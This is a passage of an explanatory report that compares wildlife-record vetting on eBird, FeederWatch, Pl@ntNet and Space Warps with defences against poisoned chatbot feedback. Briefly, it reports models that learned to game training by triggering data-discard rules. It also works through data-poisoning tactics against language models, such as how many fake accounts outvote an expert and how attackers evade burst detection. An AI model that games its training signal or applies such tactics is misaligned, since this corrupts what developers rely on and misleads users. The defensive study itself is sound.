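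The people who attacked Tay wanted a spectacle, so the damage was visible almost at once. Someone who wants revenge or wants to sabotage a competitor has a particular victim, and will therefore concentrate the poison on one name or product. A limit on the number of contributions would not stop a birdwatcher who wants prestige, because a few impressive false records are enough.

Feedback on a chatbot is private, so users can't gain a reputation from it, as a dishonest birdwatcher can by reporting false sightings, and vandals get much less amusement from it. The people most likely to put sustained effort into poisoning this feedback are those who benefit from changing the answers the model gives other users.

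## Checking contributions before they enter training

To keep a spammer's votes or a customer's mistaken thanks out of its model, a developer can check contributions before training on them. This kind of check, known as vetting, has long been used in wildlife recording. eBird does it on the largest scale, with 2 billion bird observations in its database by January 2026 (Birding Wire, 2026).

### An unusual bird in Lubbock County

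A birdwatcher who sees a common raven in Lubbock County, Texas, where the species is unusual, has to take an extra step to report it on eBird. The entry form lists only the species that local experts expect at that time of year. Software then compares the report with the county's filter, a table of the highest count of each species that the experts expect on each date. In eBird's example filter for Lubbock County, the common raven's limit is zero all year, so a single bird triggers a flag. The similar Chihuahuan raven has a limit of 10, and the barn swallow's limit drops to zero only in winter.

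Volunteers with local knowledge set these limits and revise them, in some regions every week. According to the Vermont Center for Ecostudies' *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations*, each filter in Vermont covers one or more counties. A report there of more than nine veeries, a kind of thrush, triggers a flag during the breeding season.

When it flags a record, eBird asks the birdwatcher for details, such as field notes, photographs, sound recordings and an account of how they ruled out similar species. A comment like "seen well" is not enough. eBird also asks people not to lower a count just because the software flagged it. The raven record stays off the public maps until a volunteer regional reviewer has looked at it.

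If the notes are good, the reviewer may accept the record within seconds. Otherwise the reviewer emails the birdwatcher with questions. In Vermont, if the birdwatcher doesn't reply within 14 days, the record automatically becomes unconfirmed unless the reviewer writes again, according to the Vermont Center for Ecostudies. Reviewers ask for more evidence for rarer birds, and may accept an exceptional rarity only with a clear photograph or recording. An unconfirmed raven remains on the birdwatcher's own list but doesn't enter the public data.

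Filters can't catch a photograph of one common bird labelled as another, so eBird lets anyone who submitted at least 100 complete checklists in the previous year report a wrongly named photograph or recording. The photograph or recording then goes to the regional reviewer. The software also hides checklists that cover more than 50 miles, and reviewers can hide duplicates or checklists that appear in the wrong place. When volunteers change a filter, the software also applies it to all old records from that region, so a birdwatcher may get an email about a sighting from years ago.

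### How other projects check their data

Two surveys found that most projects rely on experts, as eBird does. *Mechanisms for Data Quality and Validation in Citizen Science* (Wiggins, Newman and colleagues, 2011) reported answers from 60 projects. Baker, Drury and colleagues (2021) looked up 259 schemes that had supplied data for published research and found out how 142 of them checked records. Projects could use more than one method.

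| Method | Wiggins and colleagues, 60 projects | Baker and colleagues, 142 schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | 77% | 83% |
| Agreement among several participants | 23% | 17% |
| Automatic filtering | 18% | 10% |

Neither sample is random. Wiggins and colleagues emailed about 840 people, mostly in North America, and nearly all the projects that answered collect observations. Projects that ask volunteers to classify images usually show each image to several people instead. Baker and colleagues found no information on checking for 117 of the schemes in the later survey, which may mean only that nobody had published it.

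Projects rarely rely on automatic filters alone. All 11 projects with filters in the first survey also used expert review, and all 14 schemes with automation in the second used at least one other method. Checking by agreement among participants seemed more common in schemes with many participants and physical evidence such as photographs. iNaturalist, where users settle the name of a photographed organism by agreement, fits that pattern.

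Baker and colleagues also found that 105 schemes considered the species when checking a record, 86 considered the place or season, and only 13 considered the observer's experience.

### What FeederWatch's reviewers found

In Project FeederWatch, another Cornell Lab project, people in the United States and Canada count the birds at their garden feeders each winter. Its filters originally set each species' limit at three standard deviations above the average count for the state or province. If a count exceeds the limit, the software immediately prompts the participant to confirm it, which catches typing errors. Experts then review the confirmed reports.

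Bonter and Cooper (2008), in *Swimming in a sea of data*, described how reviewers checked unusual reports in a project that received more than 5 million observations a year. Between November 2007 and March 2008, reviewers asked for evidence on 296 reports, and 70% of the participants they contacted replied. The reviewers confirmed 104 reports, dismissed 74 and corrected 28. Two of the confirmed birds were the first of their species documented in the state.

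About half of the reports that reviewers resolved were therefore right. If FeederWatch had deleted flagged records automatically, it would have lost those two first records and 102 other correct ones. It probably lost some true sightings anyway, because the roughly 90 unresolved reports stayed out of its analyses. If half of those were also right, it lost about 45 true sightings.

FeederWatch reviewers excluded very few observations from 1988 to 2020. The project received 34 million observations in that period. Its filters flagged 1.5% of them, and 0.14% remained flagged after review because the evidence was insufficient.

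### Plausible mistakes and true rarities

A filter based on expectations accepts false records that look ordinary and makes it harder for true records that look unusual to get through.

In *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, Streby and three anonymous co-authors tested the first kind of check by submitting invented sightings to eBird in 2017. They created 196 fictitious birdwatchers, each with a believable history. All 19,295 invented records that fitted eBird's expectations entered the database.

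They also submitted records of birds slightly outside the expected area or season. A university ethics board barred the use of some of these records, leaving results for 93. eBird accepted 27 without asking the supposed observer anything. The other 66 were rejected or still awaiting a decision more than two and a half years later.

Streby and colleagues conclude that a true but unexpected record has at most a 29% chance of acceptance. The experiment doesn't support this, because all 66 records in it were false and reviewers were right to reject them. The invented sightings also came with randomly chosen stock comments, whereas someone who has really seen a rare bird may have a photograph. The 27 acceptances are better evidence that reviewers can be too lenient with mildly surprising claims.

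Their concern about true records is still reasonable, particularly when the world changes. When a bird spreads into a new county, every report of it will at first exceed the limit there. Once volunteers raise the limit, ordinary reports pass without review, and an analyst may mistake the date of that change for the date the bird arrived. Project FeederWatch's *Confirming rare birds and high counts* describes how staff revised the project's lists as the Eurasian collared dove spread rapidly across the country, so that fewer people had to confirm their reports.

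A chatbot developer would have the same problem if it screened users' corrections against what the model has already learned. If the model was trained last year, the check would treat a correction about a tax rule that changed last week as a mistake.

### A base-rate example

Rare birds need more evidence because even a careful observer's reports of them are often wrong. Let π be the share of outings on which a species is present, s the chance that an observer reports it when it is present, and m the chance that they report it by mistake when it isn't. Then

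share of reports that are right = π × s / (π × s + (1 − π) × m)

Suppose s is 0.5 and m is 0.001, so the observer reports the bird on half of the outings when it is present and on one in a thousand when it is absent. If the species is present on half of all outings, 99.8% of reports are right. If it is present on one outing in 10,000, only about 5% are right, even though the observer is just as skilled. A convincing photograph raises that 5% to about 71% if such a photograph is 50 times as likely to accompany a correct report as a false one, so the reviewer may reasonably want a second photograph.

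The effect on a whole database depends on how many errors look unusual. Suppose a million records arrive and 2% of them are wrong. The filter flags 30% of the wrong records and 2% of the correct ones. Reviewers then reject 90% of the wrong records they see and, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones. (All these figures are invented.)

| Records | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 980,000 | 20,000 | 2.0% |
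| Passed without a flag | 960,400 | 14,000 | 1.4% |
| Flagged | 19,600 | 6,000 | 23.4% |
| Flagged, then accepted | 17,640 | 600 | 3.3% |
| Accepted in total | 978,040 | 14,600 | 1.5% |

Review lowers the error rate among unusual records from 23.4% to 3.3%, which matters a great deal to anyone who studies rare birds. In the whole database, the rate only falls from 2.0% to 1.5%. Even perfect reviewers could not get it below 1.4%, because they never see the 14,000 wrong records that look plausible. Review also removes 1,960 correct records, more than a quarter of all those rejected.

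Published figures don't show which assumptions are realistic for eBird. Kelling, Yu and colleagues reported in *Emergent Filters* (2011) that reviewers marked only 1.5% of flagged records as invalid in 2010. In 2013, reviewers invalidated just under half of the 2.4 million records the filters flagged. A change in birdwatchers' accuracy is unlikely to explain this gap, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

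### Thirty seconds per record

In 2010, birdwatchers sent eBird almost 18 million observations, and its filters flagged 720,000. With more than 450 reviewers, that averaged up to 1,600 flagged records each. In May 2011 alone, birdwatchers sent over 3 million observations, and Kelling and colleagues described the reviewers as overwhelmed.

eBird has since recruited more reviewers. By 2018 there were more than 1,300, according to a later account by Kelling, and since 2002 reviewers had examined almost 23 million observations in over 190,000 hours. That is about 30 seconds per record. A Florida reviewer gives a similar picture in 10,000 Birds' *An Interview with Marie Hosch, an eBird Reviewer*. Hosch decides most cases in seconds, but a strange call can mean a long discussion with a colleague.

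Checking all 2 billion of eBird's observations at 30 seconds each would take more than 16 million hours, or about 8,000 years of full-time work. A more practical approach, which Baker and colleagues recommend for citizen-science projects generally, is to have software or other participants check most records and send experts only the doubtful ones.

The workload then depends on how strict the filter is. Kelling and colleagues built a filter for Jefferson County, New York, from past checklists instead of an expert's judgement. It flagged a species at times of year when few checklists had included it, and produced more than 3,000 flags, compared with 750 from the expert's filter. Some of the extra flags were useful. For example, the expert's filter accepted swamp sparrows all year, although nobody had reported one there before mid-April.

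To reduce the number of flags, Kelling and colleagues added a second model that estimated each observer's experience from their past checklists, and they accepted unusual records from experienced observers. The number of records needing review fell back to about the expert filter's level. The second model identified weaker birdwatchers well but gave low scores to several people with a reputation for skill. Kelling and colleagues also warn against accepting everything from one class of users. Such a rule would help an attacker who had built up a good record.

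Reviewers can also save time by concentrating on records where a mistake would do harm. In *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data*, Baker (2024) found that volunteers' identifications in the datasets studied were generally at least 90% accurate before anyone checked them. Baker then planted errors in 2% to 20% of a set of British butterfly records and recalculated how much of each species' range lay in protected areas. Small amounts of error made little difference for widespread species, but for species with small ranges, false records exaggerated the occupied area and distorted the estimate of protection. By analogy, an AI developer would have reason to check a correction about a rare disease more carefully than one about a pasta recipe.

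### Limits on accounts

An attack on a chatbot usually takes many contributions, so a developer can screen contributors' accounts as well as the contributions themselves.

The simplest screen is a limit on how much each account can add to a round of training. Shejwalkar and colleagues found such a limit highly effective against poisoned data in their simulated phone networks. With a limit of five ratings per account, an attacker who needed to plant 100 would have to run 20 accounts, which is much harder for an amateur than for a professional spammer.

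Limiting each contributor's total submissions also discards honest work. The most active third of eBird's contributors supply more than 90% of its data, and Kelling and colleagues expect regular contributors to be more skilled. Limiting how much each contributor can submit about any one subject would discard less of it. An account that submits 50 ratings about one small company deserves a closer look than a programmer who corrects 500 suggestions in a year on all sorts of code.

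Developers can also search for accounts that act together. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) described a system that grouped accounts that repeatedly did the same things at about the same times. It uncovered more than two million malicious accounts at Facebook and Instagram within a month. Those accounts were spreading spam and fake approval rather than contributing training data, but someone running fifty chatbot accounts from one script would leave similar traces.

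Attackers can evade the simpler forms of burst detection by spreading their contributions over time. If a subject normally gets 10 ratings a day, the number will typically vary by about three by chance. A hundred extra ratings in one day would therefore be obvious, but not if they were spread evenly over a hundred days. Attackers can also get past a search for exact duplicates by having a language model reword each copy.

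Honest users also produce bursts. When a new checkpoint has a fault, thousands of people may complain about it in similar words on the same day, and the developer needs those complaints. It is therefore better to treat a burst like an eBird flag, as a reason for a person to review the contributions.

### Screening what users write

A content classifier is a model that sorts text, here into acceptable and unacceptable training data. Suppose 10,000 ratings arrive and 100 are poisoned, the proportion in one of Hillel and colleagues' experiments. A classifier that catches 90% of the poisoned ratings and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones will miss 10 poisoned ratings and flag 585 ratings, of which 495 are honest. If reviewers could judge each flagged rating in 30 seconds, as eBird's do, they would need about five hours, instead of 83 to read all 10,000.

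The 90% assumption is generous because attackers can adapt, and so can the model in training, as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Another screen discards reactions whose meaning is unclear. Kongsilp's strictest feedback reader let through far fewer failures this way, but it left the assistant little to learn from. Discarding data can also teach a model to behave in ways that get its data discarded, as when Cursor's model learned to issue invalid commands. A rule for discarding data is safest when nothing the model does can trigger it. Where that is impossible, the developer can at least track how often each rule applies, since a sudden rise may mean the model has learned to trigger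 the rule.

### Asking for evidence

FeederWatch asks for confirmation while the participant is still entering the count, and Bonter and Cooper point out that the bird is often still there to photograph. Similarly, when a user marks a chatbot's answer as wrong, the software could immediately ask which sentence is wrong and whether the user has a source. The developer could save these questions for surprising corrections, much as eBird asks for more evidence for rarer birds, and skip them for complaints that need no proof, such as that an answer was too long.

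Many people won't reply. Thirty percent of the FeederWatch participants didn't, even though they had chosen to spend the winter counting birds, and chatbot users have less reason to. Treating silence as proof that a correction was false would throw away good data, so a third status like eBird's "unconfirmed" is useful. The developer could leave unconfirmed corrections out of training but reconsider them if other users report the same fault.

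Programmers supply evidence about their code without being asked. A developer can run a project's tests on a user's code or wait to see whether an edit survives. Tencent used the waiting approach in its code-suggestion tool, but the rise in accepted suggestions reflects the tool's whole method, so it doesn't show how much the waiting contributed.

Such evidence shows that code works, not that it is safe. Insecure code like that in Hillel and colleagues' experiment runs normally, passes any test that doesn't look for the missing security check, and may stay in the file for years. A developer would need a separate scan for known security faults to catch it. Passing tests are also weak evidence when the code's contributor wrote them.

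### Rejecting data that makes the model worse

Instead of judging what a contribution looks like, a developer can measure what it does to the model. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) proposed this for spam filters in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, under the name Reject On Negative Impact. For a suspicious message Q and a small set of trusted training messages T,

impact of Q = accuracy after training on T and Q − accuracy after training on T alone

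Both versions of the filter sort the same set of labeled messages, which neither version trained on. The procedure repeats this with several random choices of T and averages the results. If Q clearly lowers the accuracy, Q stays out of the training data.

Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that rejects messages if training on them lowers a spam filter's accuracy on held-out messages. They tried it on two attacks. In the first, the attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate mail. The defence caught all of these messages and rejected no ordinary ones. In the second, the attacker uses only words likely to appear in one future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The defence failed because that email wasn't among the held-out messages and the accuracy on everything else hardly changed.

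Newer versions have also had mixed results. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020), Fang, Cao and colleagues had the server test each device's update and drop those that most increased the shared model's errors on held-out data. This stopped their attacks in some cases but not others.

Cursor applies the idea to a whole batch when it tests each new checkpoint and holds back any that has become less capable. This kind of test is good at catching broad damage but poor at catching a planted falsehood, which may change the score by less than the sampling error. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions that a model answers with 80% accuracy, the typical sampling error is about 1.3 percentage points. If poisoning makes the model get one more question wrong, its score falls by only 0.1 points.

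A developer can make the test more sensitive by choosing questions to suit the batch. If 200 of the new ratings concern one company, the developer could ask both the old and the new checkpoint 100 questions about that company, with correct answers from an independent source. A rise in false answers from 5% to 50% would add 45 false answers. The test should include both open and two-option questions, since Hillel and colleagues got very different results from the two.

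Developers can better test a suspicious batch by comparing a model trained on all the data with one trained on everything except that batch. Testing the batch in isolation would have missed Clarke and colleagues' poisoned number lists, which took effect only when mixed with clean ones. Repeating the comparison for 100 groups of accounts would take about 100 extra training runs, which is feasible with a small model and slow updates but hard to fit into Cursor's five-hour cycle. Even this comparison would have found nothing in Clarke and colleagues' experiment unless a test question contained the trigger, the name Michael.

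## Combining contributions and weighting contributors

When several people answer the same question, a platform can check their answers against one another and combine them into a consensus label. It can also give some people's answers more weight than others'.

### iNaturalist's two-thirds rule

iNaturalist counts heads. As *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm* describes the rule, a record needs at least two identifications, two-thirds of the identifiers have to agree on a name, and all users' votes have the same weight.

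Requiring agreement improves quality but leaves some records without a name. Suppose two people identify plants independently, each is right 80% of the time, and they give the same wrong name whenever both are wrong. They are both right about 64% of plants and both wrong about 4%, so 94% of the names they agree on are correct. They disagree about the other 32%, which need more opinions. But if both people pick the app's first suggestion, their agreement adds nothing, and only an audit can show how accurate the accepted names are.

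### Weighting votes by accuracy

A head count wastes information when some voters are much better than others. Suppose a question has two possible answers, both equally likely beforehand, and voters make their mistakes independently. By Bayes' theorem, a vote from someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by p/(1 − p). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best rule adds up the votes for each answer using

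weight = log(p / (1 − p))

A voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If the better voter says yes and two of the weaker ones say no, yes wins by 2.20 to 0.81 and has an 80% chance of being correct. Six of the weaker voters together would outvote the better one, but five would not. A voter who guesses at random has a weight of zero. Anyone who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

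### Estimating answers and accuracy together

Platforms seldom know how accurate each person is. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the raters' accuracy and the right answers together. It starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's, and then alternates two steps. The first step compares each rater with the provisional answers and fills in a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. The second step uses these tables to recalculate how likely each answer is:

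P(answer t) ∝ (share of questions with answer t) × (product, over the raters, of the chance that each would respond as they did if t were correct)

The new probabilities replace the provisional answers, and the two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ann is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions, Ben 75% and Cal 65%, but nobody knows this. Scoring them against the majority answer gives estimates of 89%, 83% and 74%, because Ben and Cal are sometimes wrong together and outvote Ann. Under these estimates, Ann has a 37% chance of being right when she disagrees with both of the others. The next round therefore gives Ann part of the credit for those answers and takes some from Ben and Cal, which raises the chance to 46%. With enough questions, repeated rounds bring the estimates to the true accuracies and the chance to 77%. The method then selects Ann's answer over the majority's,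 without having been given any correct answers.

For this to work, raters have to answer many questions, several raters have to answer each one, and their mistakes have to be independent. Chat logs rarely meet the second condition, because hardly any two users rate the same answer.

The method also becomes unmanageable when there are many possible answers. One Pl@ntNet dataset had 11,425 plant species and 823,251 users, so a confusion matrix for every user would have contained about 10^14 numbers in total, or some 12 million for each vote.

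### Images with known answers

A platform can measure accuracy more directly by mixing in items with known answers, called gold-standard items. Space Warps, a Zooniverse project, did this in a search for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies or groups of galaxies whose gravity distorts and multiplies the image of an object behind them. The project expected about 100 lenses in 430,000 images.

The *Space Warps* project (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) made some gold-standard items by adding simulated lenses to real images, and for others used images in which experts had found no lens. At first, two in five of the images a volunteer saw had known answers, and this share fell to one in ten as the volunteer gained experience. Volunteers learned immediately after answering whether they were right, but couldn't change their answer.

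Software used these items to keep a confusion matrix for each volunteer. Every image started with a probability of 2 in 10,000 of containing a lens. If a volunteer spots 90% of lenses and correctly rejects 90% of other images, each lens report from such a volunteer multiplies the odds by nine, so five such reports raise the probability above 90%. A volunteer who was wrong every time would be as useful as a perfect one, because the software would reverse the answers.

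About 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications in eight months and narrowed the search to 3,381 images. A second round with harder gold-standard items refined this set. Marshall and colleagues expected the final sample to contain over 90% of the lenses, although only about 30% of the candidates would be real. They had removed simulated lenses that were hard to spot, so the 90% figure is probably too optimistic for real ones. According to *Space Warps II. New Gravitational Lens Candidates from the CFHTLS* (2015), most of the votes on lenses the project missed came from less skilled volunteers. Using only the skilled volunteers' votes would have recovered 40% of those lenses.

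The clearest measured gain was a reduction in effort. Galaxy Zoo's standard was 40 volunteers per galaxy. Dickinson, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Galaxy Zoo*, cite a study that applied Space Warps' method to Galaxy Zoo's labels. The method increased the classification rate by 500% and cut the effort by a factor of about 6.5, to the equivalent of six volunteers per galaxy.

Gravity Spy, another Zooniverse project, also uses gold-standard items to train people. Its volunteers sort glitches, bursts of noise in the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors. Beginners choose between two options and unlock further types of glitch by classifying gold-standard items correctly. Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Gravity Spy*, report an A/B test in which volunteers who trained this way were more accurate and contributed significantly more classifications than those who faced every type from the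 start.

Gravity Spy originally planned to save its volunteers' time by taking its gold-standard items from the glitches that its image-recognition model had classified with high confidence. This worked poorly because some of those classifications were wrong, and a volunteer who labeled such a glitch correctly would have been marked wrong. A chatbot developer who tests raters on answers graded by a language model runs the same risk.

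Gold-standard items provide little information about volunteers who leave early. Gravity Spy's volunteers make an average of 235 classifications before dropping out, but the median is two. In Space Warps, a volunteer's first 60 images included about nine simulated lenses. If the volunteer spots 80% of lenses, an estimate based on those nine will typically be off by 13 percentage points.

Gold-standard items, whose correct answers are already known, are a weak defence against a targeted attack. Someone who wants to promote one false claim can answer everything else honestly, and gold-standard items on other subjects will only increase that person's weight.

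### Pl@ntNet's algorithm

Pl@ntNet bases a user's weight on how many species that user has identified correctly. It does this because it has too many species to use confusion matrices, and many users vote too few times for it to measure their accuracy. Of the 823,251 users in its researchers' dataset, 310,564 had voted only once.

The algorithm starts by giving every user a weight of 0.74. For each observation, it adds up the weights of the users who voted for each proposed name and picks the name with the highest total. The observation is valid if that total is at least 2 (the confidence threshold) and at least 70% of the weight of all votes on the observation (the agreement threshold). Pl@ntNet trains its model only on valid observations.

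Next, the algorithm counts the species that each user has identified correctly. A species counts in full if the user uploaded a valid observation of it under the winning name. It counts as a tenth if the user only voted for the winning name on somebody else's observation, because a person in the field can see more than a photograph shows. The total, rounded to a whole number, is n, and the user's new weight is

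w = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74

The algorithm then chooses the names again with the new weights and repeats the cycle until it converges. Joly, Bonnet and colleagues, in *Cooperative learning for biodiversity monitoring*, describe a nightly run of two to three hours that updates only the users and observations affected by new data. The formula gives these weights:

| Species identified correctly | Weight |
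|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 2.05 |
| 50 | 5.63 |
| 321 | 15.5 |
| 1,145 | 30.5 |

A user with eight species can validate an observation alone if nobody disagrees. Three new users who agree can also validate one, with a combined weight of 2.23. If a user with 50 species then proposes a different name, that name gets 72% of the total weight and becomes the valid label.

Pl@ntNet's researchers decided against measuring skill by how often a user agrees with other users, because botanists would get less weight than the average user. Many species are rarely observed, so few other users vote on a botanist's identification, and those who do may choose a common lookalike. For example, if a botanist who works on difficult plants agreed with the majority on 70% of them, and a beginner who uploads only dandelions agreed on 99%, the log-odds formula would give the botanist a weight of 0.85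 and the beginner 4.60. Joly and colleagues point out that a user's true success rate has a similar flaw, because someone can have a high rate by identifying only a few very common species.

### How it compares with other rules

Pl@ntNet's researchers compared four methods on 6.7 million observations from southwestern Europe. For ground truth, they used the votes of 98 users they had identified as botanical experts. These experts had voted on 26,811 of the observations, and users had disagreed about 1,263 of those.

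| Method | Correct on all expert-checked observations | Experts' species recovered from disputed observations |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 97% | 71% |
| Votes weighted by agreement with the majority | 98% | 73% |
| Two-thirds rule | 60% | 41% |
| Pl@ntNet | 99% | almost 90% |

The first column puts the two-thirds rule at a disadvantage, because an observation without an accepted name counted as an error and the rule never accepts a name on a single vote. Only 64% of the expert-checked observations had more than one vote, so the rule could score at most 64%. On the rest, the only vote was the expert's, which was also used as the correct answer, so a majority vote always matched it.

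The disputed observations are a better test, although the experts' own votes were counted there too. Pl@ntNet's advantage on these observations mainly shows that counting species is a good way to find the botanists without knowing who they are, which is the purpose of the weights. Pl@ntNet's method also leaves more data for training than the two-thirds rule, which accepted only 23% of the 6.7 million observations.

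The researchers also tried giving Pl@ntNet's image-recognition model a vote. When they treated it as an ordinary user, it gained so much weight that it outweighed the human users, and the next model would have learned mostly from its predecessor's predictions. A fixed weight of 1.7 prevents this. It is too low for the model to make an observation valid alone, but high enough to block a wrong name backed by two users with weights just under 2. Results were best when the model's vote counted only if it gave its answer a probability of at least 70%. However, the model's high probabilities were too high on disputed observations, so the researchers advise correcting them before using this rule.

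### How many accounts outvote a botanist

Weighting makes Sybil attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. The slides by Joly and colleagues show earlier weights of 0.3 for a new user and 15 for an expert who has identified 321 species. An attacker would need 51 new accounts to outvote that expert. With the later starting weight of 0.74, the expert's weight is 15.5 and 21 new accounts are enough. The higher starting weight gives genuine newcomers more say, but it also cuts the number of accounts an attacker needs by more than half.

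The number of accounts an attacker needs also depends on the goal. Making a false name valid against the expert's vote requires 70% of the total weight, which takes 49 new accounts. But nine are enough to push the expert's share below 70%, which removes a correct observation from the training data. If nobody else has voted, three new accounts can make a false observation valid.

A patient attacker needs fewer accounts. One with eight correctly identified species has a weight of 2.05, so eight such accounts outvote the expert with 321 species, and all eight can use the same common plants. The formula helps this attacker because weight grows more slowly than the number of species, so spreading the work over several accounts produces more total weight than putting it all into one. (These figures follow from the formula alone and ignore any other checks that Pl@ntNet makes on accounts.)

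### Caps on influence

*The Influence Limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) proposed a cap on each account's influence in systems that recommend items using people's ratings. Each account starts with a small amount of credit, which limits how far its ratings can move the system's prediction. Once the true outcome is known, the account gains credit if its rating improved the prediction and loses credit if its rating made the prediction worse. An account's net harm therefore can't exceed its starting credit. If every account starts with 0.01 units, 100 fake accounts can together do at most one unit of net harm.

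Honest newcomers also start with little influence, so the system wastes some of what they know. But it eventually makes full use of people whose ratings are informative.

The guarantee covers only the total, so a patient attacker could use many small improvements on familiar subjects to offset one large error on the subject they care about. Separate credit for each subject would help, but honest users would then have to earn credit from scratch on each one. The method also needs true outcomes, which a developer can get for code by running tests but can seldom get for personal advice.

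Pl@ntNet could use a simpler cap that doesn't depend on outcomes, such as limiting the combined weight of all accounts with fewer than eight species to 2 on any one observation. No number of new accounts could then outvote the expert or make the expert's observation invalid. The patient attacker's accounts would escape the limit, but only after each had earned eight species.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

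Community Notes, which adds users' explanatory notes to posts on the social network X, has a different defence. Contributors rate each proposed note, and X shows it only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The core of its published algorithm predicts each rating as

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings. The positions place raters and notes on a scale that tends to reflect political differences. If raters at one end like a note and raters at the other end dislike it, their positions account for the pattern, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. The positions can't account for support from both ends, so that support raises the helpfulness score, which has to pass a threshold.

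A hundred fake accounts that always vote alike look like a single faction, so their support counts for less than that of a hundred people with varied voting records. To get around this, an attacker has to build accounts on both sides with believable histories of disagreement. But the rule can also hold back an accurate note because one side rejects the facts. A chatbot developer could apply the rule to contested subjects, but would need many raters with known voting records to rate the same answers.

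### Trusting, ignoring or inverting raters

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, bring signed weights into the training of a reward model. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns from raters who compare two behaviours of a simulated robot. While it trains the reward model, it also learns a trust value α for each rater:

P(rater prefers behaviour i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

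The method learns a value, α, for each rater, which describes how closely their choices follow the reward model's scores. If behaviour i scores two points more than behaviour j, a rater with α = 1 prefers i 88% of the time, one with α = 0 half the time, and one with α = −1 only 12% of the time. Training tends to raise α for raters whose choices match the scores and to move it towards zero for those who choose at random. For raters who consistently prefer the worse behaviour, α becomes negative, so their choices count in reverse. Unlike a consensus vote, the method does not need several raters to judge the same pair.

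In one test, three simulated raters were reliable and a fourth was adversarial, tending to prefer the worse behaviour. A robot trained with TriTrust-PBRL completed a sweeping task about 85% of the time. Two rival methods hardly learned the task, and a third succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. On a walking task with a more mixed group of raters, TriTrust-PBRL reached a score of about 950 and stayed there. A version that used Dawid and Skene's approach to errors learned more slowly, levelled off at about 850 and dropped to roughly 700 near the end of training.

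On the walking task, an adversarial rater was often more useful than a random one. With two reliable raters, two random ones and 500 comparisons in total, the robot scored 533 if the fifth rater was adversarial and 263 if random. This is because the method can extract information by reversing the choices of a rater who consistently lies, but random choices contain no information to extract. The advantage disappeared as the number of comparisons grew.

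TriTrust-PBRL needs more reliable raters than adversarial ones. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons can't show which group is honest. The method starts with equal trust in all raters and scores of zero, which lets the larger group set the direction. In simulations with ten raters, it found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. With one reliable rater and three adversarial ones, it failed in all 200 runs. An attacker with enough accounts could therefore make the method count honest raters' votes in reverse.

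Selective dishonesty is also a problem. Simulated raters who were adversarial only part of the time ended up with trust near zero or slightly above it, so the method ignored their ratings instead of inverting them. Someone who lied about only one company would probably keep a high trust value, because each rater has a single value for all subjects. The experiments also used at most ten raters, whereas a chatbot has millions of users, many of whom rate very little.

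### Trust based on the consensus

In January 2026, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, tested a simpler way to earn trust. They studied a network that pays language models according to the scores that their answers receive. The raters were five small models rather than people. After each round, the network multiplied a rater's trust by

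1 + λ × (0.5 − d)

where λ sets the speed of change and d is the distance between the rater's score and the consensus, as a fraction of the scale. The consensus was itself an average weighted by trust.

Tian and colleagues tested a method of combining raters' scores that worked no better than a plain average. They simulated four kinds of attack, including random scores and scores that were always too low. With 80% of the raters malicious, the shifts in average payment for answers under the two methods differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

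The cut-off of 0.5 explains part of the failure. In the test without attackers, the five raters' average distances from the consensus were between 0.09 and 0.21, so trust would tend to rise to the upper limit for all of them. That includes one rater that tended to prefer worse answers, whose scores had a correlation of −0.49 with the answers' measured quality. A stricter cut-off would separate the raters better, but it would not stop attackers who stay near the consensus or control enough raters to move it.

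In ordinary conditions, the median, which ignores how extreme the outlying scores are, correlated more strongly with measured quality than the plain average did (0.75 compared with 0.58). But when 80% of the raters gave scores that were too low, payments fell by 57% under the median and 52% under the average, because the malicious raters were in the majority. Tian and colleagues suggest basing trust partly on occasional tasks with more reliable answers that attackers can't change by voting, much like Space Warps' gold-standard items.

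### Questions of taste

Accuracy weights assume that each question has one right answer, so on matters of taste they can reverse a minority's votes. Suppose 70% of users prefer short answers, 30% prefer detailed ones, and everyone votes for their preference 80% of the time. The majority always favours short answers, so users who prefer short answers appear to be right 80% of the time and get a weight of 1.39, while those who prefer detail appear to be right 20% of the time and get −1.39. The negative weight turns their votes for detailed answers into votes for short ones. A plain count would have recorded that 38% of votes were for detail.

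Hosseini and colleagues likewise warn that their method is appropriate only when raters share an objective. A consensus can also be wrong about facts that few people know. Speakers of a minority language may be the only users who can tell that a translation is bad, but they lose weight if their votes differ from everyone else's, as Pl@ntNet's botanists would have.

A developer can avoid much of this harm by using accuracy weights only for questions that have a ground truth, such as whether code runs or whether a date is right. Li and colleagues' method for separating corrections from optional preferences would help sort the feedback. For preferences, the developer could count each account equally and train the model to adapt to each user, so that people who like detail get it without imposing it on everyone else.

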